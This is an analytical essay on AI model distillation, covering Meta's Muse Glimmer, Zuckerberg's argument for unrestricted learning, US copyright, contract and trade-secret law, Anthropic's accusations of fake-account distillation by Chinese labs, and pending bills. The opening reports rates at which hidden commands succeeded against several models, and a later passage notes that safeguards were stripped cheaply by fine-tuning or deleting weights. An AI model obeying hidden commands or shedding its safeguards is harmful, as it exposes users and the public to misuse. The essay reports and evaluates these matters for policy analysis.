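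The results were mixed. In a privacy test, Muse Glimmer revealed information it should have withheld in 26.4 percent of cases, compared with 53.4 percent for Qwen and 12.1 percent for Gemma. Gemma's lower rate was partly due to it sharing less overall, including less of the information it was supposed to share. Hidden commands succeeded against Muse Glimmer 28.4 percent of the time, compared with 25.6 percent for Gemma and 40.3 percent for Qwen. Meta could train Muse Glimmer to protect private information and resist hidden commands because it controlled the teacher's instructions and could screen every record. A developer that buys answers from a rival can screen them too, but it gets only the safe behaviour that its questions happen to elicit.

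### Whose model was the teacher?

Nobody contests Meta's distillation, since it owned both models. Meta has also invited others to distill from Muse Glimmer. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the official model description, lists generating training data for other models among the intended uses.

The dispute is about developers that distil a closed model against its owner's wishes, as American laboratories accuse Chinese ones of doing. Congress could ban this kind of distillation and leave everything Meta did to make Muse Glimmer legal, if it defined the offence by the lack of permission rather than the technique.

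## The principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe"

Even a ban limited to distillation without the owner's permission would conflict with the principle Zuckerberg wants to protect, that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described his essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation. His argument for leaving distillation alone has four steps:

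1. Open-weight development depends on models learning from other models.
2. Every AI model derives from human knowledge.
3. People may learn from anything they can observe.
4. Distillation is learning from something one can observe, so the United States should not restrict it.

The first step is largely true, even of closed models. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes the many datasets and models that developers built from the answers of OpenAI's models, although OpenAI's terms forbade using those answers to build competitors. But a developer can also use its own model as the teacher, as Meta did, or another developer's open-weight model. *License to Distill*, a legal analysis from Variant, an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the big laboratories, mentions that Thinking Machines distilled open Chinese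 models to build its model Inkling. Open developers need answers from closed models less as open-weight teachers improve.

The second step is also true, but it works better as a complaint about fairness than as a legal argument, because someone can draw on common knowledge and still own the result. Westlaw's headnotes, for example, derive from court opinions that nobody owns, and its editors generally keep to the court's own language. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit still found enough of a "creative spark" in the headnotes for copyright.

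Most of the argument therefore depends on the last two steps.

### Learning, copying and access

American law has separate rules for learning from something, copying it and getting access to it. Someone who reads a cookbook in a shop may go home and cook from memory, but she may not print and sell copies or break into the shop at night to read it. The law leaves learning almost entirely unrestricted because copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts or ideas in it. Zuckerberg's principle sounds obvious because it describes learning well.

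A machine cannot learn from a text without copying it, so permission to learn is of little use to a developer without permission to copy. Zuckerberg could reply that permission to learn should include permission to make copies used only for learning. Judge Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren supports him, but Judge Chhabria rejected that comparison, and even Alsup applied the four fair-use factors rather than a general right to learn.

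How much access the principle justifies depends on what "can" means. If it means "are able to", the principle covers even what someone sees by breaking in. If it means "are allowed to", hardly anyone would disagree with the principle, but it doesn't help Zuckerberg, because the dispute is about whether a customer who promised not to train a competing model is allowed to train one anyway. He probably meant something in between, such as anything a person can see without breaking in.

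Zuckerberg writes that learning from what one observes is "how the world works", but confidentiality agreements are also part of how it works, and they limit how people can use what they learn. An engineer who signs one is not allowed to use some of what she lawfully observed and learned at one job in her next job.

### Six cases

| Case | Access | Copying | Result under the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
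| Distilling one's own model | The developer owns the teacher | Needs no other company's permission to copy the answers | Allowed |
| Distilling an open-weight model whose licence permits it | Anyone can download the weights | The owner has agreed | Allowed |
| A paying customer trains a rival model, against the terms | Paid for, on a condition the customer breaks | Answers that probably have no copyright owner | Allowed, unless promises count |
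| The same through false accounts | Obtained by deceiving the owner | The same kind of answers | Depends on the meaning of "can" |
| Training on AI answers that people have posted on the web | Open to everyone | The same kind of answers, often mixed with human writing | Allowed |
| Training on a pirated book | Obtained from someone with no right to supply it | A protected work | Depends on the meaning of "can" |

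Nobody disputes the first case, in which a laboratory distils its own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, calls this use legitimate and routine. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that most people in the field also accept distillation by academic researchers, as long as they aren't building a commercial competitor.

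The second case is just as clear, but only because the licence permits it. Some open-weight licences don't. Henderson and Lemley found clauses against training other models in the licences of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Meta's own Llama 2.

Zuckerberg's principle is strongest when applied to AI answers on the public web. Users post them constantly, and researchers have published WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. A developer that scrapes the web will pick up some answers from competitors' models without trying to. The developer made no promise to the company whose model wrote them, and as Henderson and Lemley put it, terms of service don't "run with" the output.

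The developer still has to consider the website's terms. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), a paper on training data without copyright problems, notes that Reddit, X and many news organizations have changed their terms to address AI training. A robots.txt file, which asks automated visitors to stay away, gives a site less protection. In December 2025, Judge Stein ruled in the OpenAI litigation that ignoring such a file does not count as bypassing a technical barrier under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to Barry Sookman (2025).

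The principle justifies too much when it is applied to false accounts and pirated books. In both cases the developer sees the material only because somebody has broken a rule. If the principle excuses that, it also excuses training on a stolen manuscript or a competitor's leaked weights, which Zuckerberg surely doesn't intend. He would have to add a condition that the access was lawful. Singapore's copyright exception, which has such a condition, is roughly what his principle would look like as a statute.

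With that condition, the principle does not cover the pirated book. Alsup drew the same distinction when he separated Anthropic's lawful training from its unlawful library. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during training, argues that a developer cannot fix this later by changing the model's output, because the unlawful act was complete when the developer acquired and copied the work.

The lawful-access condition also settles the case of false accounts, at least morally, but not the case of a paying customer who used a real name and broke a promise.

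### Who owns a model's answers

As of December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on whether a company may distil a competitor's model, so lawyers have to argue from related cases. The closest case between two AI laboratories was xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI, but it concerned departing employees, and a judge dismissed it in February with leave to amend (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). CSIS's *Protecting Our Edge*, congressional testimony from a Washington research centre, notes that current intellectual-property law was not designed with distillation in mind.

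Copyright would be the natural tool for a laboratory, because it binds even people who never accepted any terms. But American courts have recognized copyright only in works with a human author. The Congressional Research Service lists a living garden and a monkey that photographed itself among the authors that have failed this test. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a court in Washington applied the same rule to a picture that an AI system had made on its own, and an appeals court agreed in March 2025. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* concludes that if nobody owns copyright in a model's answers, training on them infringes no copyright.

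The rule has limited exceptions. A person who edits an answer heavily can own the edits, and when a model reproduces a passage from a copyrighted book, the passage still belongs to the book's author. Some scholars also think that whoever designs a model or writes the prompt can be closely enough involved in the result to count as its author. These exceptions don't help the laboratories much, because OpenAI and Anthropic both assign any rights they might have in an answer to the customer.

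A laboratory could instead claim copyright in its weights or its selection of training data, and argue that its model's answers are adaptations of them. Variant considers both claims weak because a training process, not a person, sets the weights, and collecting nearly everything on the internet is not a creative selection.

If a court found a copyright, *Ross* would be the laboratory's best precedent on fair use. Ross trained its system on a competitor's material to build a direct substitute, which is much closer to distilling a rival than to anything Meta did in *Kadrey*. But people, not a model, wrote the headnotes that Ross used. The Third Circuit also specified that it was not deciding a case about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. And a laboratory that relied on *Ross* would be arguing for a narrow reading of fair use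 while authors were suing it over its own training.

### Whether a contract can forbid distillation

Without copyright, a laboratory has to rely mainly on its terms of service. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. The version of Microsoft's terms that Henderson and Lemley collected banned using its AI services to improve any other AI service. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these clauses apply whether or not anyone owns the answers. Variant thinks a customer who clicks to accept such terms has probably made a valid contract.

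Whether a court would enforce the clause is less certain. At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI company that had sought damages or a court order for a breach of its terms; companies had only suspended accounts. Henderson and Lemley expected clauses against competition to be even harder to enforce in court than clauses against harmful uses.

Their main reason is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. A distiller would argue that the laboratory has given its answers away and is using a standard form, which every customer must accept, to control what people do with them. On this argument, the form creates a private copyright in something Congress left free. The judge who stopped X from using its terms against the scraping company Bright Data reasoned similarly.

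The laboratory would reply that copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Most courts accept this argument. The judge in the X case also distinguished contracts that experienced companies negotiate with each other.

Anthropic has argued the distiller's side of this question in court. Reddit sued it in June 2025 for scraping posts to train Claude in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law preempted Reddit's claims. On 30 March 2026 the federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to a California state court. An article on Mondaq suggested that other website owners might now bring similar claims. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, and Anthropic has since raised preemption again in the state court, where a win would weaken its own terms of service.

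The case closest to that of the paying customer is probably *Fastcase v. Alexi*. Alexi, which sells an AI tool for lawyers, had a licence to Fastcase's legal database. Fastcase accused it of using the data for AI in ways the licence did not allow, and Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to prohibit such use. Proskauer (2025), a law firm, reports that Fastcase ended the licence and sued for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets, and that in December 2025 Alexi asked the court to restore the arrangement temporarily. Fastcase has a stronger position than an AI laboratory would, because people compiled its database and it licensed the data to a known business for a known purpose.

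Competition law gives the distiller another defence. A company may usually refuse to deal with a competitor, but courts look harder at a company that sells to everybody on condition that no buyer competes with it. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn*, customers alleged that LinkedIn gave other companies access to its data interface only if they promised not to build competing products. In March 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim go ahead, though he doubted that the agreements went that far. A distiller would have to show that the no-compete clause harms competition across the market, not just its own business. That is hard to show against one laboratory among several, particularly when anyone can download a strong open-weight model instead.

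Even a laboratory that overcomes these defences can sue only the party that made the promise. If a customer sells a year of conversations with Claude to a company that trains a model on them, the customer has broken its contract, but the company has not, unless Anthropic can show that the two worked together.

A business that negotiated its own contract with OpenAI and broke it to train a rival model would probably lose in court. The outcome is much harder to predict for someone who only clicked to accept the standard terms.

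### Trade secrets and computer access

American trade-secret law forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", including misrepresentation, but expressly allows reverse engineering, which is studying a product to work out how it functions. A distiller with a valid account would say it is reverse engineering.

*Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the trade secret law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes the opposing theory, in which the secret is everything the model has learned, at a cost of billions of dollars. Under this theory, distillation differs from taking apart a product because the laboratory sold only controlled access to the model, not the model itself.

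A model's answers are hardly a trade secret, because the laboratory sells them to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, thinks the case would be different if distillers obtained hidden reasoning or token probabilities, but he sees no evidence that they do. Toner raises the narrower possibility that a distiller who recreates a competitor's training data might be improperly acquiring a trade secret.

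False accounts make the laboratory's claim stronger. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company used bots to collect millions of life-insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could have looked up each quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many could still count as improper means. Variant thinks the ruling helps a laboratory that catches a company running thousands of accounts. Sokhansanj doubts that it applies to distillation, because the case concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. His argument is stronger, because the insurance bots rebuilt the database they were querying, while a distiller never gets the weights. Variant acknowledges that no court has treated a model's answers as a stand-in for the secrets behind them.

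The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act concerns only access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the act, because he had misused his access but not exceeded it. By that reasoning, a paying customer who breaks a service's terms does not violate the act by doing so.

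A company faces much greater legal risk if it opens new accounts under false names after the laboratory has banned it. Sokhansanj compares this to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used others' credentials to access records on a state website. But to sue under the act, a laboratory must show at least $5,000 in losses. Courts disagree about whether the cost of investigating the intrusion counts, and a distiller that pays for its queries does no damage to the servers.

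American law is thus strictest about deception, which is also where Zuckerberg's principle is weakest. But it can do little about deception from abroad. Sarah Tishler, a partner at Beck Reed Riden, told The New York Times that addressing conduct outside the country through an American court would be "very challenging" (quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). An American start-up that distils openly under its own name would have a better defence but be far easier to sue.

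### The charge of inconsistency

Critics of the closed laboratories, including Henderson and Lemley, say the laboratories scraped other people's work without asking and now want to stop others from doing the same to them. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, repeats the critics' view that OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on material they took almost entirely without consent or payment. Sokhansanj adds that the laboratories also benefit from open-source software, published research and their users' conversations.

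AI laboratories also distil one another's models. Elon Musk testified in the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this.

The laboratories' first defence rests on consent. A distiller agreed to terms and broke them, or lied about who it was, whereas a laboratory that scraped a public web page often agreed to nothing. This difference matters legally, because courts enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept more readily than a notice at the bottom of a page. But it shows only that the distiller broke a promise, not that the laboratory had permission, and an author whose book turned up in LibGen never had the chance to ask for a promise. The defence also fails wherever a laboratory ignored terms that did bind it, as Reddit accuses Anthropic of doing.

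The laboratories also point to cost. Anthropic complains that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and expense of developing them independently. Beck Reed Riden contrasts a reported cost of more than $2 billion for GPT-5 with about $6 million for DeepSeek's R1. That comparison is misleading because the smaller figure covers only the marginal cost of computing for training, and because R1 came out months before GPT-5 and so was not distilled from it.

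The point is stronger if it rests on substitution, because a distilled model competes with its teacher for the same customers, whereas a chatbot does not usually replace the particular book it learned from. Ross lost its case largely because it built a substitute. But authors can reply that they also spent years on work that a developer absorbs in seconds, and that if Chhabria is right about market dilution, large numbers of machine-written books could compete with theirs too.

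A laboratory can object to the loss of safeguards in distilled models without contradicting anything it has said about books, because the objection does not depend on ownership. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. The drop in safety among DeepSeek's distilled models gives this warning some support. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, cautions that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a distillation campaign adds.

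The argument is less convincing as a reason to restrict distillation in particular, because models can lose their safeguards in many other ways. According to Henderson and Lemley, researchers removed ChatGPT's safeguards for less than a dollar with OpenAI's own customization service, and in another experiment, deleting 3 percent of a model's weights was enough. If the danger is capable models without safeguards, a rule should cover them however the developer trained them. That rule would also cover open-weight models made without distillation, so Zuckerberg would like it even less than a restriction on distillation.

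### Whether books and model outputs go together

Anyone who thinks a laboratory may train on books without permission, because you can learn from anything you can observe, has to accept that learning from a model's answers is not wrong in itself. Training on the answers is easier to defend, since a book has an author with a copyright and a model's answer usually has neither. Someone who holds this view can still object to unauthorized distillation on other grounds, such as a broken promise or the use of a false name.

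If terms of service can stop a customer from training on Claude's answers, a website's terms can stop Anthropic from training on the site's posts, provided Anthropic accepted them. A laboratory could consistently enforce its own terms if it bought its books and respected the contracts it had made. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books and its arguments against Reddit make it hard to describe Anthropic that way.

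Someone can consistently defend distillation and still want developers to pay authors. Copyright exists to give people an incentive to create works, and a model answers questions without that incentive. An author who holds this view would reject Zuckerberg's principle for books, because a person wrote them, but could accept it for model outputs.

The companies that build the models do need a return on their investment, though. If competitors can reproduce an expensive model cheaply, laboratories may spend less on the next one or sell it to fewer people. Variant expects them to limit public access to their newest models and sell mainly to businesses under negotiated contracts, which would leave less for anyone to observe.

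Congress has protected this kind of investment before without treating it as authorship. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives the owner of a chip layout ten years of protection against copying, but lets competitors copy the layout to study it and use what they learn in their own original designs. A similar law for AI would have to specify whether a student model that has its own weights but behaves like its teacher is an original design or a copy.

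## How the US government and Congress have treated distillation

When Zuckerberg published his essay, no American statute dealt specifically with distillation. The policy he was arguing against was still taking shape in a White House memo, a bill that one House committee had approved, and statements by officials and rival laboratories. Almost all of it concerned Chinese companies accused of training on closed American models without permission.

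### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI had suspected since early 2025 that DeepSeek was distilling its models, and in February 2026 it told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was still doing so. Google reported the same month, without naming a culprit, that its Gemini model had received more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out its reasoning.

Anthropic published the most detail. On 23 February it accused three Chinese companies of collecting answers from Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers.

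| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

Besides collecting Claude's answers, DeepSeek had it grade answers against a set of criteria, so that DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

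Anthropic later accused Alibaba of distillation on a larger scale. According to Johnson, the alleged campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, through 25,000 false accounts. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic accused a fifth company, Zhipu, of distilling the cybersecurity skills of leading American models.

### How strong the evidence is

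Anthropic said it had identified the three companies in February from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and the infrastructure they used. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic's case against MiniMax was probably the best supported, because Anthropic caught that campaign in progress. The timing matched MiniMax's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify its conclusions.

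The accused companies said little. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the charges.

It is harder to show how much the companies gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1 percent of the total and far fewer than the 800,000 samples it used to distil R1. That doesn't prove the effect was small, since Muennighoff and colleagues improved a model considerably with 1,000 examples.

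Anthropic released better evidence in October. The journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the company trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the complete reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. Using the full reasoning instead of summaries therefore added 8.6 points, but the comparison doesn't show how the student would have scored without training on Claude's output.

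The October disclosures are also relevant to trade-secret law. Sokhansanj thought a laboratory would have a stronger case if distillers had obtained hidden reasoning, but he had seen no evidence that they had. Anthropic now says they did obtain reasoning, in large amounts.

Two industry representatives have estimated how much distillation has reduced the American lead in AI. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation (quoted in Seth (2026), *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to Just Security, he testified that distillation had helped cut a lead of 12 to 18 months to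 between four and six months.

Both men work for organizations that want the government to act, and nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without distillation. The same article cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which has less at stake. The institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones on cybersecurity by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. That supports the claim that the gap has narrowed, but better research or more computing power could equally explain the change.

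Other critics question the word "theft". Fortune (2026) pointed out in February that the line between illicit distillation and standard industry practice is blurred. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, objects that much of the discussion assumes distillation is theft, despite important differences between the two.

### The White House memo and the charge about Kimi K3

The White House issued a memo on 23 April titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models", also known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed it. The memo cited government information about foreign entities, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, and warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" from China. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a brief from a think tank that favours government action, recommended that the administration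 add specific ways to hold distillers accountable and address their access to advanced chips.

On 22 July Kratsios made a more specific charge, writing on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's newest model, to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform built for large-scale distillation of American models. He also said Moonshot had trained its models on GB300 servers, advanced Nvidia machines that it had recently bought or used through Thailand.

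Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this, and Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment before publication. The government may have had intelligence it could not release, but the public has only his statement. Fable was new, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot had probably done most of the pre-training before it could collect any of Fable's answers. Those answers could still have contributed to later stages of training, where a good teacher model helps most with reasoning and agentic tasks.

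### What officials and the laboratories wanted

In the same post, Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation, used to make smaller and more efficient models, "plays a vital role" in open innovation. He objected to distillation that was large-scale, covert and aimed at proprietary American technology. That puts him closer to Zuckerberg than a reader of the essay might think, since both would protect what Meta did with Muse Glimmer. He did not say in the post what he thinks of a small company that breaks a rival's terms under its own name.

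Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his agency views Chinese distillation as intellectual-property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. American courts have not adopted that view, and copyright law gives it little support. But Greer's office doesn't need a court to agree before it investigates another government's trade practices and responds with tariffs, though it would have to connect the distillation to the Chinese state.

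Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones and that he would look into them in the coming weeks. But Axios pointed out that the government had no detailed safety standards for American models yet.

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, was more worried about the remedy, warning that rules presented as safety measures could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Advocates of open models also worried that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on all open-weight models, including those not derived from closed models.

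Anthropic has pressed hardest for action. It argues that distillation undermines American export controls by giving Chinese laboratories the advantage the controls are supposed to deny them. It also says distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so tighter chip controls would limit it. It published a policy paper on the subject in May, during President Trump's visit to China. Amodei repeated the request for controls in July. He also argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because a developer cannot update or withdraw them.

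OpenAI agrees with Anthropic about distillation but is more careful about open models, and it publishes one. A spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese models "are not an argument against openness". OpenAI wanted a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly, but it had not explained how open-weight models would fit into it.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

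Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the main bill on distillation, H.R. 8283, on 15 April 2026. He called distillation "the new frontier of Chinese economic coercion", according to WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 a week later.

The introduced text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), protects only closed models with an American owner. It calls its target a "model extraction attack", which means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorization in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

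- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions, including contractual ones;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's output to develop or improve another model.

Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the queries, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on much the same signs in February. Training that complies with the owner's terms, or that the owner has expressly authorized, is not an attack.

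Under the third item in the list, a developer that uses its real name and pays its bills can commit a model extraction attack just by breaking the terms of its contract. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that supports the bill's aim, considers this too broad. The laboratories write the terms, so a company could change what counts as an attack by editing its website. Some of those terms are very broad. A German programmer who used one of Microsoft's AI services to improve her own small model might have counted as an attacker under the version of the terms that Henderson and Lemley collected.

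The bill sets up three sanctions against foreign distillers and against foreign businesses that sell them access through false accounts:

1. The State Department would have 180 days to find out who has carried out attacks, and would then publish the attackers' names on a public list for up to five years.
2. A committee of officials from several departments would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations to which exports need a licence. The vote could also cover their affiliates.
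3. The President could block a company's property in the United States. Anyone who knowingly dealt in blocked property could face a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

Only the public list is automatic. The committee must vote on whether to list a company but may decide against it, and the President may choose to do nothing. The vote is required only for companies identified after the first assessment is complete, so the conduct that Anthropic reported in February would not by itself require one. The President's power to block property is not limited to those companies.

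In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expected the act to need five more federal employees and $35 million through 2031. It expected very few additional people and entities to face penalties.

### The bill on NIST guidance

The AI Cyber Defense Act came more than two months after Zuckerberg's essay. Johnson (2026) reported it on 22 October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Its sponsors are Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. They want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to write voluntary guidance for companies on preventing distillation attacks.

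The guidance would cover attacks by "entities of concern", meaning foreign people or organizations based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or acting under the direction of a company based there. NIST's director could designate others. Because the standards are voluntary, the bill as Johnson describes it would not punish laboratories for ignoring them or distillers for their attacks. The bill would also set up a roundtable of officials and companies on using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

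NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from the sharing that open developers depend on. Zuckerberg's essay doesn't make this distinction, and the agency would find it difficult. A definition based on terms of service would repeat the problem in Huizenga's bill, while one based only on deception would not cover a company that openly distils a rival's model on a large scale.

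Harrigan's reasons are economic. He told Johnson that Chinese companies can stay only six to twelve months behind American ones while spending 5 to 10 percent as much, then overtake them when the American market falters. Copying is cheaper, as he says, but the percentages are his own estimate, and a company that relies on distilling a rival's models will find it hard to overtake that rival by the same method.

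### Would the bills catch an American developer?

Suppose an American start-up opens a Claude account in its own name, pays for a million answers, trains a competing model on them in breach of Anthropic's terms and publishes the weights.

Under Huizenga's bill, the start-up's conduct very probably counts as a model extraction attack, because it broke terms written to prevent that conduct. But the sanctions apply only to an "entity of concern", which the bill defines as "any foreign person or entity" that meets one of three tests. The first two concern ties to China, Russia or another designated country, and the third is carrying out a model extraction attack.

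The start-up's position depends on whether "foreign" describes both "person" and "entity" or only "person". The much more natural reading is that it describes both, which would exclude American companies. The bill's stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries, and "foreign" would achieve almost nothing if "entity" covered every American company. The Budget Office also described the bill as aimed at foreign entities. The sanctions support this reading too, since the Entity List is for foreign organizations and the law behind the blocking power covers property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If "foreign" described only "person", any entity that carries out an attack would qualify, including an American one. The technical argument for that reading is that "person" in federal law normally includes companies already, so "entity" must add something.

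An American developer would therefore almost certainly escape the sanctions, even if it had used false accounts, but a French one would not, because the third test covers any foreign company. The table shows how both bills would apply to several cases.

| Developer and conduct | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | AI Cyber Defense Act |
|---|---|---|
| American, breaks a rival's terms under its own name | An attack, but almost certainly no sanctions | Outside the guidance unless NIST designates it |
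| French, does the same | Sanctions possible | Outside the guidance unless NIST designates it |
| Chinese, uses false accounts | Sanctions possible | Subject of the guidance, but no penalty |
| Any nationality, distils an open-weight model | Not an attack | Probably not an attack, once NIST has defined one |
| Any nationality, trains on answers that others posted online | Probably not an attack, since it queries no model | Depends on NIST's definition |

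Zuckerberg wrote that the country cannot lead "if we restrict ourselves on this front". Neither bill directly restricts Americans. He could reply that Huizenga's definition already describes what some American developers do, so a later Congress could extend the sanctions to them by deleting one word. A court might also be more willing to enforce a laboratory's terms once Congress had called breaking them an attack. Both worries are reasonable, but they concern what Congress or the courts might do later.

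The act could also affect Americans who use Chinese models. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would restrict what Americans can export to it, but would not stop anyone from downloading Kimi K3. If the government blocked Moonshot's property, a company that paid Moonshot for access would have to stop. Free downloads might remain legal because the sanctions law exempts "informational materials", but it is uncertain whether that covers a model's weights.

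### Other measures and where they stood in December

The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) announced a different approach on 23 July. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let American laboratories share information about distillation and other threats and coordinate their responses. It would also shield them from antitrust law if they notified the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and proved that they had stayed within the rules, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal. An American open-weight developer might still worry that its largest competitors could agree on whom to treat as a threat.

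Supporters of Huizenga's act also looked for a faster route through Congress. In June, Huizenga offered its text as an amendment, apparently to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). This version put the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department. The Rules Committee decides which amendments the House will consider, so offering one does not guarantee a vote. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate's version had cleared committee.

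The Senate committee's bill, *S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), addresses distillation of Chinese models rather than American ones. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, section 1651 would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, as well as models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation. Thinking Machines, an American developer, distilled open Chinese models to build Inkling, so it might be unable to sell Inkling to the Pentagon even though it had permission to use those models. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which was distilled from an American model, would have an advantage there.

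The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would apply a similar ban across the federal government and include software built on Chinese models. Private companies could still use these models, but those that sell to the government would have a reason to stop.

| Measure | First public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the essay** | | |
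| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | 15 April | Pending; a House committee approved it on 22 April |
| White House memo on distillation | 23 April | Issued |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | 15 June | Congress was still working on the defence bill |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | 23 July | Pending |
| **After the essay** | | |
| China FIREWALL Act | 1 October | Pending |
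| AI Cyber Defense Act | 22 October | Pending |

None of the later measures protects distillation in the way Zuckerberg asked. The AI Cyber Defense Act comes closest, because it would require the government to say which kinds of distillation are acceptable.

The administration could put companies on the Entity List without waiting for Congress, but Zhou reports that it had listed none for distillation by mid-October. A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the administration to list companies for distillation and Congress to pass Huizenga's bill. On 20 November, a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) recommended penalizing illicit extraction.

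Zhipu's case suggests that a listing would not achieve much. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military, but Anthropic still accused it of distilling American models in 2026. A listing makes chips and other American technology harder to get, but it does little to stop a company from obtaining a model's answers through a reseller.

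### The laboratories' own defences

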